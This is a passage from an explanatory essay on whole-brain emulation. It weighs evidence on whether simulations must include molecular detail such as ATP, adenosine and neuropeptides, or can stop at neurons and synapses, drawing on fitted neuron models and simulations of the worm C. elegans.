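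Adenosine also seems to be a main cause of sleep pressure, the need for sleep that builds up during waking hours. A model that includes this effect has to track a chemical over a whole day as well as spikes that last about a millisecond.

On the Roadmap's ladder, a spiking network is at level 4, the concentrations of ATP, adenosine and cyclic AMP are at level 6, and the activity of the enzymes that convert one into another is at level 7. Adding one molecule therefore takes the model two or three levels further down. A single variable also cannot always represent several related substances. According to Cao, neurons also have receptors that respond to guanosine, a relative of adenosine, and the two substances' effects overlap only in part.

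Biologists still argue about some of these routes, including whether astrocytes actively release neurotransmitters at all. One of the reviews Cao cites on signals from astrocytes is titled "Do astrocytes really exocytose neurotransmitters?"

EuanMcLean doubts that a modeller could replace ATP with its average concentration and ignore the fluctuations. This doubt is reasonable given the number of routes by which ATP can affect spiking, but the argument lacks estimates of how much ATP concentrations vary in a healthy brain and how strongly spiking responds when they do. A game usually plays the same on a console even though the supply voltage fluctuates and can affect the transistors in several ways.

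Some routes are also harder to summarise than others. Sleep pressure changes slowly, and a few numbers that rise while the simulated brain is awake may be enough to represent it. Cyclic AMP acts within a second and inside individual cells, so an average over the whole brain would miss each neuron's recent activity.

### Where the additions might end

Adding a missing variable to a model does not automatically make the model closed. Suppose that spikes alone do not predict later spikes, because adenosine also has an influence:

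P(future spikes | past spikes) ≠ P(future spikes | past spikes and past adenosine)

Once the modeller adds adenosine, the model has to predict future adenosine levels as well as future spikes. Adenosine levels depend on the ATP outside cells and on the enzymes that break that ATP down. The amount of ATP outside cells depends partly on what astrocytes release, which depends on the calcium inside them. Cells need fuel and oxygen from the blood to make ATP, and blood flow depends on the width of the vessels, which nitric oxide helps control. Neurons release nitric oxide, so the chain of dependencies leads back to the spikes. EuanMcLean adds that electromagnetic fields, ion channels and thermal fluctuations affect how ATP spreads. Including these factors makes the model more closed but harder to run.

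Cao objects to drawing the cut-off at the boundary of the neuron, where a modeller would measure what goes in and what comes out and ignore the chemistry between. One reason is that the output has to include changes inside the neuron, since these alter how it will respond next time. Another is that spikes are not a neuron's only output, because a single dendrite can produce local spikes and release neurotransmitter with little or no effect on the rest of the cell. The unit that matters may therefore be smaller than a neuron. Godfrey-Smith adds that a neuron that receives the same stimulus repeatedly fires differently each time, and he regards this variation as raw material for adaptation, more than "mere noise". A modeller could still represent the neuron by its inputs and outputs, but would need to include more of them than a list of spike times, along with an internal state that carries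 over from one response to the next.

The descent may have a stopping point even if none is obvious, because each link in the chain may weaken the effect. Suppose each link passes on a tenth of the change it receives. A 10 percent change in the first quantity then becomes a 0.01 percent change after three links, and the modeller could replace the far end of the chain with a constant. But if some links amplify the change, or if many weak influences act together, the far end may matter. To decide where to stop, the modeller needs measurements of how strongly each quantity affects the next, which a list of connections does not contain.

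EuanMcLean accepts that closure comes in degrees, and told a critic only that possible abstractions of the brain are less closed than one might naively expect. This is a much weaker claim than that the brain has no program. A modeller can accept it and still ask whether a particular abstraction is closed enough for a given purpose.

There is some reason to think that a brain simulation need not track individual molecules. Godfrey-Smith describes the inside of a cell as a "molecular storm", a phrase he takes from the biophysicist Peter Hoffman. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the forces on the cell's working parts are much stronger than any those parts can exert. Cells work by biasing this random motion, so that vast numbers of mostly meaningless changes produce a consistent result. Godfrey-Smith uses this to show how unlike a machine living matter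 is, but it also suggests that a model may be able to include the bias without simulating each collision, at least where many molecules take part. That would not settle how much detail the model needs between the level of spikes and the level of chemical concentrations.

### Influence or noise

Rafael Harth raised the best-known objection in the comments under *Is the mind a program?*. He thought the evidence too weak, because a mechanism that could affect firing might still do nothing important. Leaving ATP out of a model might remove only a source of error. The model might get some isolated spikes wrong, while the brain's redundancy kept the overall computation much the same. If ATP did do something useful, a programmer might be able to replace it with a little extra code. Harth proposed a stricter standard, requiring critics of the neuron doctrine to find a mechanism outside it that plays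 a major computational role.

EuanMcLean agreed that each mechanism is doubtful by itself, but replied that there are so many of them that at least one probably matters. If 20 candidates each had an independent 10 percent chance of mattering, the chance that at least one mattered would be about 88 percent, but the expected number that mattered would be only two. A modeller who found those two could add them and stop, so the reply supports a somewhat more detailed model, but not endlessly adding finer detail.

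Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar criticism. The argument also requires showing that the mechanisms that matter take a lot of computation to simulate, and his intuition was that a model could represent enough of them in simplified form. He would accept a simulation that differed from him no more than he differs from his usual self when very sleep-deprived. A model that held adenosine, one of Cao's own examples, at the wrong constant level might meet this generous standard, although it would never get sleepier as the day went on.

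Another commenter, Seth Herd, wrote that he still largely believed the neuron doctrine after 23 years in computational neuroscience. In his view, most of the brain's other mechanisms maintain or regulate the flow of information between neurons, and the rest take relatively little computation to simulate. He also argued that if consciousness needed all these interactions to be exactly right, people would lose it whenever they entered a magnetic field or their electrolytes were out of balance. This is a fair objection to requiring every detail, but a weaker one to requiring particular details, because a brain can tolerate a disturbance to its chemistry and still fail without that chemistry.

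Some mechanisms other than spiking seem to meet Harth's standard. Cao cites a 2016 experiment in which astrocytes directly controlled behaviour in living fruit flies, including startle responses and movement in response to chemicals. Her references also include a 2013 experiment in which adult mice learned better after researchers grafted human glial progenitor cells, which develop into glia, into their forebrains. Effects on what an animal does or learns are stronger evidence than a change in the firing of a few cells.

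Neuromodulators are the clearest example. *Everything and More* reports that every neuron and synapse in the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* is subject to neuromodulation and that modulators can switch a whole circuit on or off. In people, drugs can quickly bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring. The article suggests that functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, may have to become "subneural functionalists" and look for the relevant functions below the level of the neuron. It presents this as bad news for emulation.

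How hard a brain is to simulate depends on how far below the level of the neuron its functions lie. The evidence from neuromodulators counts against models that contain only wiring and spikes. It does not show that a model must follow individual molecules, since a concentration and a rule for its effects may be enough. Most of the evidence cited for this view concerns whether a wiring diagram is sufficient, and a simulation could include much finer detail than a wiring diagram before it became impossible.

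Relevance also depends on what the copy is for. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* considers the demand that a copy share all the causal powers of the original. Under that demand, copying a Chinese speaker's ability to understand Chinese would require copying all of that person's memories and emotions, which is more than the ability requires. Similarly, an artificial heart need not do everything a living heart does, so long as it does what the patient needs.

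### Experience and behaviour

EuanMcLean's third condition is about conscious experience. His essay belongs to a series, *Computational functionalism on trial*, about the theory that a mind consists in the computation a brain performs. The series concludes that this theory is probably wrong as an explanation of phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. Someone who only wants to reproduce what a brain does can replace the third condition with a weaker one, that the description must determine the organism's behaviour, and any internal steps of interest, to within some tolerance. A model could meet this weaker condition and still fail EuanMcLean's if experience depends on something that doesn't affect behaviour.

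On some theories of consciousness, simulating a brain in more detail would not make the simulation conscious. *Everything and More* describes a biological theory, defended by the philosopher Ned Block, on which the brain's specific biological machinery is essential to experience. If that is true, even a perfect simulation on a digital computer would presumably lack experience, because added detail would not give the computer that machinery. On the global workspace theory, by contrast, a mental state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, and a fairly coarse model might make states available in this way. Neither theory covers how much detail is necessary to predict what an animal will do.

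*Everything and More* suggests one connection between the two questions. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so copies without feelings might have no motivation and never act. This would be a serious problem for a machine that had only the brain's beliefs, but it is less serious for an emulation, which also copies the processes that lead from hunger to muscle movement. If the model includes those processes and they work correctly, it will reach for food whether or not it feels hungry.

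Godfrey-Smith is mostly concerned with experience too, and his claims about abilities are modest. He accepts that a robot could genuinely perceive, learn and remember, in a broad sense of those words, but denies that it would do so in the same fine-grained way as a living system. He thinks this difference matters for what, if anything, the robot feels. He argues against a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with silicon chips one at a time. Chalmers assumes that the person's behaviour stays the same throughout and finds it implausible that their experience would fade. Godfrey-Smith rejects the assumption, arguing that the person must behave more and more differently as the chips accumulate, for instance in the timing of their actions or in how much those actions vary from one occasion to the next.

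This is a claim about behaviour, and it bears directly on emulation. But Godfrey-Smith says only that the behaviour would differ at some level of detail. He does not estimate whether the difference would exceed the brain's own noise.

Cao says she is concerned with whether another material could reproduce the brain's functional organisation, not with consciousness, so her evidence is more relevant here than that of most writers who hold this view. But part of her case depends on the medium being physical. A chip that replaces one neuron in a living brain has to detect real molecules of nitric oxide or adenosine, and Chirimuuta sees no efficient way to reproduce a neuron's many chemical sensors without the original chemistry. In a software emulation of the whole brain, the neighbouring cells are also software, and a molecule's concentration is a number passed between parts of the program,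 so the emulator still needs all the variables but doesn't need physical sensors.

Cao mainly doubts that a model could reproduce the full range of an organism's mental states in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter there, and she points to neural networks that reproduce some sophisticated abilities within a plausible margin of error. She also allows that a model of a few hundred milliseconds of perception or action may be able to ignore plasticity, although some forms of adaptation work even that fast. A model that has to learn a route and remember it after a night's sleep would need to include plasticity.

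## The view that a middle level of detail is enough

A system can lack a program and still have a level of description at which a modeller can stop. Consider a gas in a sealed cylinder. Nobody wrote a program for it, and each of its molecules collides with others billions of times a second. Yet anyone who knows the number of molecules N, the temperature T and the volume V can calculate the pressure p without following a single molecule:

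p = NkT/V

Here k is a constant of nature. If a piston halves the volume at constant temperature, the pressure doubles, whatever the individual molecules were doing beforehand.

The gas example shows a gap in the argument that emulation requires a lot of computation. The argument's premise is that no program is available for the brain, and its conclusion is that the modeller must work down through finer levels of the biology. Without a program, the modeller does have to find some other causally closed level, but can start with the coarsest and stop at the first one that works. The modeller has to simulate molecules only if every coarser level fails.

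Rosas and colleagues use the word "software" for any closed large-scale level, so they would say that the gas runs software. If a brain had no software in that sense, it would have no such level, and the descent to finer detail would follow. But nobody designed the gas to run software, so the fact that nobody designed the brain to run any isn't enough to show that it has none.

The gas example proves only the logical point. Gas molecules are interchangeable, but each neuron has its own connections, so swapping two neurons would change the network. Ion channels of one type in a small patch of membrane are much more like the gas, because the voltage depends mainly on how many are open. People who think a middle level is enough therefore usually want to keep the individual neurons and synapses and summarise the molecules.

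### Noise and the detail it hides

The brain's parts are unreliable, so whatever the brain does reliably cannot depend on their finest details. When a spike arrives at a synapse, each of the small sacs that hold neurotransmitter, called vesicles, may or may not release it. The probability of release ranges from less than 0.1 at some sites to more than 0.9 at others, according to a textbook cited in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote this study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

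He also collected estimates of how precise the brain's quantities are. A neuron's voltage has a resolution of 6 to 7 bits, or about 100 distinguishable values, according to one estimate. The strength of a synapse has at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 levels, according to another. A model that stored the voltage to ten decimal places would keep digits that the cell's own noise obscures.

Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard for emulation requires only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's noise. Suppose that spikes reach 1,000 synapses on a neuron, and that each synapse independently transmits with a probability of 0.1. On average 100 will transmit, but the number varies between occasions with a standard deviation of about 9.5, the square root of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9. A model that used a probability of 0.101 would average 101 transmissions, a difference too small to detect from any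 single response.

However, an error that always goes in the same direction does not average out. Over 1,000 repetitions, the random variation in the average shrinks to about 0.3, so an excess of one becomes easy to detect. A slow process that responds to long-run averages, as some forms of learning might, could then make the model drift from the original. If the model is meant to run for hours or days, the standard therefore has to hold for averages over that time as well as for single spikes.

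To apply the standard, experimenters present the same stimulus to a neuron several times and check whether the model's prediction differs from a recording by more than the recordings differ from one another. Carlsmith notes that a neuron's responses may vary because of influences the experimenters did not control, such as the state of the surrounding network, and that some of these may matter to the brain's task. If they do, experimenters who treat all the variation as noise will accept a model that is too crude. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that it was an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness of its synapses in complex ways.

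Noise can also make a coarse description worse. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny protrusions of a dendrite that hold very few molecules of some kinds. Sandberg and Bostrom report that a chemical switch that is stable in a larger volume can become unstable in a spine, and a model based on average concentrations would not capture this. They suggest that a model could use the statistics of the molecular complexes without simulating each one in detail.

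They are fairly hopeful that synapses can be simplified. About 200 chemical species take part in changing a synapse's strength, but many may be redundant ways of carrying out a few core functions, such as starting a change and maintaining it. They think a single number per synapse is very likely too simple, but a handful of variables would probably cover most of what experimenters have observed. In 2008 they did not know whether a model would also need the full chain of reactions.

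### Why cells that process signals might be easy to summarise

Noise tolerance explains why a coarse model could work, but not why the brain should have a convenient coarse level. The economist Robin Hanson, who attended the 2007 workshop, offers a reason in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

Hanson defines a signal processor as a device that has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and its outputs. The device's physical state can vary in vastly more ways than its signals can. If all this other variation affected the signals, the device could not do its job, so whatever designed it must have kept the signals mostly separate from the rest. Hanson calls this decoupling. Natural selection has shaped brains to process signals for millions of years, so he expects brains to be decoupled too. A modeller would then need only the signals and the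 rule by which each part turns its inputs into outputs. He allows for an exception, because a device can sometimes make use of random variation.

Hanson's evidence includes the artificial ears that 200,000 people were using at the time, none of which simulated the physics of a living ear. He also points out that people can still do most jobs after a blow to the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters.

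Hanson was answering Timothy Lee, who had argued that computers are easy to emulate because a designer specified which of their details matter, and that natural systems have no designer. The gas example shows that a system without a designer can still be easy to summarise. Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011) makes two better objections. One is that nobody made an artificial ear by scanning a natural one. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and built a new device to do that. Nobody has a comparable specification for the brain.

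Lee's other objection is that natural selection does not select for ease of simulation. He gives the example of proteins, chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. Biologists knew the parts and understood the chemistry fairly well, but he thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes".

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that brain cells, unlike protein folding or the weather, were designed to process signals. He thought that replacing human workers would require only decent signal-processing models of each type of cell. In a later interview, Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said that emulation requires these models, cheap computers and sufficiently detailed scans. He considered none of the three good enough yet.

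Lee's example has been less convincing since 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with an accuracy close to that of laboratory methods. AlphaFold had learned from known structures and did not simulate the physics of folding, so it is sometimes possible to predict the result of a complicated physical process without following its steps. Predicting a brain is harder in at least one respect, because each prediction becomes an input to the next and errors can build up.

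Econlib (2012) published a different criticism, calling Hanson's theories of minds as signal processors "eccentric tautologies". Hanson's argument depends on "signal processor" meaning a system in which selection favoured a particular relation between inputs and outputs. The criticism would be fair if the term covered anything with inputs and outputs, because it would then include systems such as the weather.

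Even in the narrower sense, the argument shows only that the brain's signals probably have far fewer variables than its atoms do. Hanson acknowledges that nobody knows how many the signals have. Some of the chemicals that Cao describes, such as adenosine, may themselves be among the signals. A neuron also has to stay alive, so selection did not shape it for signalling alone. Hanson would also be satisfied with the equivalent of a worker on mild drugs, which is much less than a copy of a particular person.

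Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. A process inside a cell can affect how the brain performs a task only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore replace the cell, even if it omits other details. The signals include hormones, gases and electric fields as well as spikes, and the model's responses must change with learning as the cell's would. The rule that connects the cell's inputs to its outputs could still be very complicated.

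### Whether one neuron can change a decision

Modellers would have to be more careful about errors if small disturbances in single cells regularly changed what an animal did. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, tested the effect of stimulating a single neuron in the barrel cortex of rats, the region that receives signals from the whiskers.

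*What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour* describes how the experimenters first trained the animals to lick when they felt a train of electrical pulses in the cortex. Such pulses activate an unknown number of cells. Once an animal could report weak currents, the experimenters mixed in trials in which they stimulated only one neuron, making it fire about 14 spikes.

On average, this induced a response in 5 percent of trials. The effect varied greatly from cell to cell. Neurons that were probably excitatory, meaning they make other cells more likely to fire, biased the rats only weakly towards responding. Neurons that were probably inhibitory had stronger and more variable effects. The rats' reaction times were long and variable.

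Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the brain region and the neuron stimulated. Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single neurons in the thalamus, which relays whisker signals to the cortex, and found that the animals responded no more often than in trials without stimulation. This surprised them because that part of the thalamus has relatively few neurons. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that strong activity in one highly sensitive cortical neuron could improve detection. In another experiment, mice learned to detect a single spike in each of about 300 neurons, or five spikes in each of about 60.

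Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, wrote that the mechanism remained unresolved. One candidate explanation comes from *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* (2021), which simulated a network of spiking neurons. In the simulation, as in the animals, the probability of a response depended little on how long or strong a constant stimulus was, but strongly on whether the stimulus was regular or irregular.

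These results count against replacing groups of neurons with their average activity, and suggest that inhibitory neurons need particular care. They are less of a problem for models that keep every neuron, because such a model can represent 14 extra spikes. An omitted molecular process could still matter if it caused errors of this size, although the effect on the rats was small even after they had been trained to detect exactly this kind of change. But the experiment disturbed one neuron at a time, whereas a faulty model may get millions of neurons slightly wrong at once, and the mice needed only a few hundred extra spikes.

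In other experiments, the brain has tolerated damage surprisingly well. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which researchers cut whole dendritic branches off neurons in the visual cortex. This destroyed thousands of synapses but did not significantly change which orientations the neurons responded to. That result does not show whether the neurons' other functions survived equally well.

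### What experts presume

The consensus in the 2007 workshop's informal poll was levels 4 to 6, though two participants thought finer detail might be necessary at first and two others were more optimistic about coarser models. The consensus covers a wide range of detail, because level 6 adds ion channels and the concentrations of many chemicals to the spikes and synapses of level 4. Someone who accepted much of Cao's evidence about ATP could therefore still have voted with the majority.

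Sandberg and Bostrom report that John Fiala, who proposed the scale, considered level 4 the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain. But he thought a full account of the brain's computation would probably need level 6 or finer, because ion channels, messenger molecules such as cyclic AMP, adaptation at the level of proteins, and random transmission at synapses all contribute to it. Other participants thought that even capturing what is specific to an individual would need at least level 5.

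Some genetic evidence suggests that molecular details distinguish one person from another. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe a common variant of the COMT gene associated with better working memory. The gene codes for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. An emulation of a particular person might therefore need to include the rate at which that person's brain removes dopamine. But it can represent that rate as one number in an equation, without simulating the protein's molecules.

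The poll is weak evidence about what neuroscientists in general believe. The 13 participants Sandberg and Bostrom name include Hanson, who had written about the economics of emulation since 1994, Ralph Merkle, who had estimated the brain's computing power in 1989, and Randal Koene, who now works at the Carboncopies Foundation. Carlsmith thinks strong selection effects probably influenced who was there. People who believed that emulation required simulating every molecule would have had little reason to attend a workshop on how to achieve it.

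A more recent survey has the same problem. McKenzie and colleagues questioned 22 people who work on preserving human bodies and brains for possible revival. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular details. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are probably more optimistic than other scientists. They also asked where memories are stored, but a model may need chemistry to use a memory even if the chemistry does not store it.

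Carlsmith found that experts' answers depended heavily on what they took as the default. Some, such as Markus Meister, who studies the retina, started from simple models that had already had some success and wanted a strong reason to add anything. Others started from the full complexity of the biology and would leave something out only for a strong reason. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, told him that with so much still uncertain, one should use the most conservative estimate of the computing power required.

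Two such experts can agree on all the evidence. Nobody has shown whether most of the chemistry is necessary, so those who presume simplicity have a reason to omit it and those who presume complexity have a reason to keep it. Carlsmith points out that neuroscientists know so little that anyone who begins with a strong view and demands proof of the contrary is unlikely to get it. He also distinguishes how to do neuroscience from how to bet on what it will eventually find.

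The sensible default depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. A scientist who starts with a simple model of a circuit can add to it later, but someone who must buy a computer large enough for an emulation has more reason to prepare for complexity.

The record of simple models is also hard to interpret. Larson suspects that they have succeeded mostly in easy cases. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that they have done best in the senses and the control of movement because inputs and outputs are easier to measure there, not because the neurons are simpler.

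He describes a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives. Models that treat each neuron as a single compartment reproduce these rhythms. In a study that simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, very different settings gave similar results. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told him that its biology also ensures smooth transitions between modes of operation, which most models fail to capture.

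### Replacing a neuron with a fitted model

Fitted models can replace some of these presumptions with measurements. The modeller chooses a simple model with adjustable parameters, gives it the same inputs as a neuron, and adjusts the parameters until its outputs match the neuron's as closely as possible. The modeller then tests the model on inputs that were not used in the fitting. If it still predicts the neuron well, the details it omits were not necessary for that prediction.

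Some simple models are derived mathematically instead of trained. Sandberg and Bostrom describe how Eugene Izhikevich reduced the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the classic account of how ion currents produce a spike, to a model with two variables. The reduced model needs about one ninetieth of the arithmetic and produces a similar range of firing patterns, but its variables no longer correspond to particular currents.

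Carlsmith lists 17 attempts to predict neurons with computational models. The five below illustrate the range.

| What the model predicted | Real or simulated cells | Type of model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes from the retinas of salamanders and rabbits in flickering light (2001) | Real | Filters followed by a threshold-like step | Predictions about as close to a recording as repeated recordings were to each other |
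| Spikes from a salamander's retina viewing natural images (2019) | Real | Three-layer neural network | Correlation above 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability |
| Spikes of pyramidal cells with current injected into the cell body (2012 review) | Real, in a dish | Simple spiking models | 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes |
| Response of a pyramidal cell to varied patterns of synaptic input (2003) | Simulated | Two-layer neural network | 94 percent of the variance, compared with 82 percent for one layer |
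| Spikes of a neuron with detailed ion currents (2005) | Simulated | Simple spiking model with adaptation | 96 percent of spikes, to within 2 milliseconds |

The 2001 model of the retina meets the noise standard, at least for flickering light. The tests on cells in a dish are less informative, because current injected into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, where much of the complexity may lie.

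David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London attempted a far more demanding fit, which they released as a preprint in 2019 and published in 2021. They tried to match a detailed compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a type of neuron in the cortex. According to Carlsmith's account of the preprint, they fed random spikes to this simulated cell through 1,278 synapses. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, for each millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell would spike.

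A seven-layer network with 128 channels per layer, which applied the same filters at every moment in time, explained 94.6 percent of the variance in the voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. An extensive search among fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, did not produce a good fit.

For spikes, the network scored 0.9911 on a measure called AUC. This is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond in which the cell fired higher than a random millisecond in which it did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Because spikes are rare, a high score does not rule out frequent false alarms. If a cell fires once a second, a network could score 0.99 while raising about ten false alarms for every real spike.

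Beniaguev, Segev and London then removed the simulated cell's NMDA receptors, which respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate. The current through these receptors depends on the voltage of the surrounding membrane and lasts a relatively long time, so inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can strengthen one another. Without NMDA receptors, excitation relied on AMPA receptors, the other main type of glutamate receptor, and a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The simulated cell still had its branches and its other ion channels, so most of the difficulty seems to have come from one kind of molecule. A list of molecular mechanisms could not show this, because it does not measure how much each contributes.

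The size of the network was surprising given an argument by Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Each dendritic branch may do a little processing of its own, but the branches form a tree, so there cannot be more of these operations than inputs. In Carlsmith's example, adding ten processing branches to a model neuron with 1,000 inputs takes only about 11 percent more arithmetic. Several experts found this kind of argument persuasive, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not. The seven-layer network does not refute the argument. Beniaguev and his colleagues describe the network's complexity as an upper bound and think a much smaller one might do the same job.

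The fit is good evidence that a model can leave out the biophysics inside a cell. The network gave nearly the same output as the detailed simulation without computing the voltages and currents in each compartment. For this simulated cell and these inputs, the level of incoming and outgoing signals was close to causally closed. The network does not follow the cell's internal steps, so by the strict definition it only simulates the cell. A brain model built from such networks could still count as an emulation at the level of signals between cells. Such a model might still need a lot of computation, since this network performs about ten million multiplications for each simulated millisecond.

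A network's match to a detailed compartment model is much weaker evidence about living neurons. Druckmann told Carlsmith that he did not think it was obvious that the usual detailed compartment models capture what a neuron does. If they leave something out, a network trained to match them will leave it out too. De Schutter said that nobody could yet reliably measure how a real neuron turns a specific pattern of synaptic inputs into an output. Experimenters cannot record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. Random inputs may also fail to trigger effects that occur only when spikes arrive together on the same part of a dendrite.

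The fit does not cover learning or slow chemistry either. A network trained on a cell with fixed synapses describes that cell at one time. To model the cell over a day, the modeller would have to add rules for how its synapses change and how substances such as adenosine alter its responses. These rules might be simple, but the modeller cannot find them by matching the cell's output from one millisecond to the next.

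A less drastic approach keeps the biophysics but uses fewer compartments. Software typically divides a scanned neuron into thousands of them. Linssen and Koene report that modellers can usually merge many of these while preserving the cell's electrical characteristics and its responses to inputs. The error rises gradually as the number of compartments falls. There is no established rule for how many are enough, and the number needed depends on the test, for instance on how complicated the input spikes are.

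If there were a sharp cut-off, like the one between a computer's circuits and its bits, the error would stay near zero as the modeller removed detail and then rise suddenly. If the error instead rises gradually, the modeller has to decide how much to accept. Linssen and Koene propose to base that decision on how well the emulated individual performs a wide range of skills, because errors that seem negligible one at a time may have large effects in combination.

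## What simulated worms, flies and mice show about the detail needed

A model that matches one neuron almost perfectly can still fail as part of a network, where its small errors become inputs to other cells. Simulating a whole nervous system is therefore a better test of how much detail is needed. Researchers have built such simulations for worms and flies, and partial ones for fish, mice and humans. Some work surprisingly well with very little detail. When one fails, it is often hard to tell whether the model is too coarse or has the wrong numbers in its equations.

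### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through electron microscope images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the diagram contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. It combined parts of several worms, but researchers have since mapped individual worms.

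A wiring diagram is probably not enough to simulate a worm, because modellers have had one for a long time and still have not finished. A living worm crawls, searches for food, follows gradients of salt and temperature, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells that it associates with harm. Each existing model reproduces only a small part of this behaviour. The worm also fits poorly on the Roadmap's ladder, because only a few of its neurons seem to spike. The motor neurons probably signal with voltages that rise and fall smoothly, so a spiking neural network would misrepresent them.

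The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, offers models of the worm at several levels of detail, from simple spiking units to compartment models with ion channels. Experimenters have recorded from only a small number of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers infer many parameters from other organisms. The simulated neurons make a simulated body crawl, but the body sends no signals back to them.

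BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, closes this loop. It divides each of its 136 neurons into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and includes 14 types of ion channel, so it is at about level 5. The neurons drive 96 muscles, and the simulated surroundings affect the sensory neurons. The virtual worm follows a chemical gradient with a realistic zigzag.

Very little of this detail comes from direct measurement. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the modellers checked their single-neuron models against electrical recordings from five neurons and assigned parameters to the others by functional group. They adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium imaging, which records activity through a protein that brightens as calcium enters a cell. The correlations between pairs of neurons in the model differed from those in the worm with a mean squared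 error of 0.076, or typically by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the modellers had fitted the synapses to this kind of data, the error measures how close the fit is, not whether the synapses are right. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of "a specific behavioral regime", not a digital twin of the worm's whole nervous system.

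BAAIWorm also has no neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids that neurons release as signals, often to cells they do not touch. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them, and a recent survey identified 461 pairs of a neuropeptide and a receptor that responds to it. Zanichelli and colleagues say no simulation of the worm accounts for neuropeptides.

### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

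Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring diagram predicts the way signals travel. They used light to activate single neurons in the heads of 113 worms, one every 30 seconds, and recorded how the other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, a signal reliably travelled from one neuron to the other by some route.

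They then tried to predict the same responses from anatomy. Their model used the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram, its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression data, and common assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to respond more strongly. But across all pairs, the model predicted the size of the response less accurately than giving every pair the average response would have (R² below 0).

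Wrong parameters might have caused the poor agreement, because anatomy gives only a rough idea of a connection's strength and can suggest the wrong sign. The neuron AFD, for example, has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but excites it through neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements, without adding any connection that was missing from the diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor. This result is more informative than the first because they had fitted the model to the same measurements it was supposed to match.

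The wiring diagram itself seemed to leave out some signals. Neurons package neuropeptides and some neuromodulators in containers called dense-core vesicles, and worms without the *unc-31* gene cannot release these normally. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 such mutants, the results matched the diagram better than those from normal worms did, though still poorly.

The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the wiring-based model predicted that three other types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way. Some signals that depended on dense-core vesicles arrived in less than a second, so a modeller cannot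 treat them all as slow background adjustments.

These findings count against a worm model based only on wiring, however well tuned, but they do not show that the model needs finer biophysics. BAAIWorm computes ion currents in thousands of tiny compartments and still lacks neuropeptide signals. A much simpler model could represent each neuropeptide by its concentration and a list of the neurons that detect it. The Roadmap puts chemical concentrations one level below ion channels, but a modeller can add them without simulating the channels.

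Neuropeptides explain only part of the mismatch. Randi and colleagues say that plasticity, the worm's internal state, and wrong assumptions in their model about timing and nonlinear responses may also contribute. They immobilised their worms, and the genetic changes that made the experiment possible also made the strain far less active than normal worms. Randi and colleagues add that signalling by diffusion may be especially well suited to such a small animal. In a larger brain it could be slower, weaker or more local, so a mammal's wiring diagram may leave out less than the worm results suggest.

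### A fly brain with one tuned number

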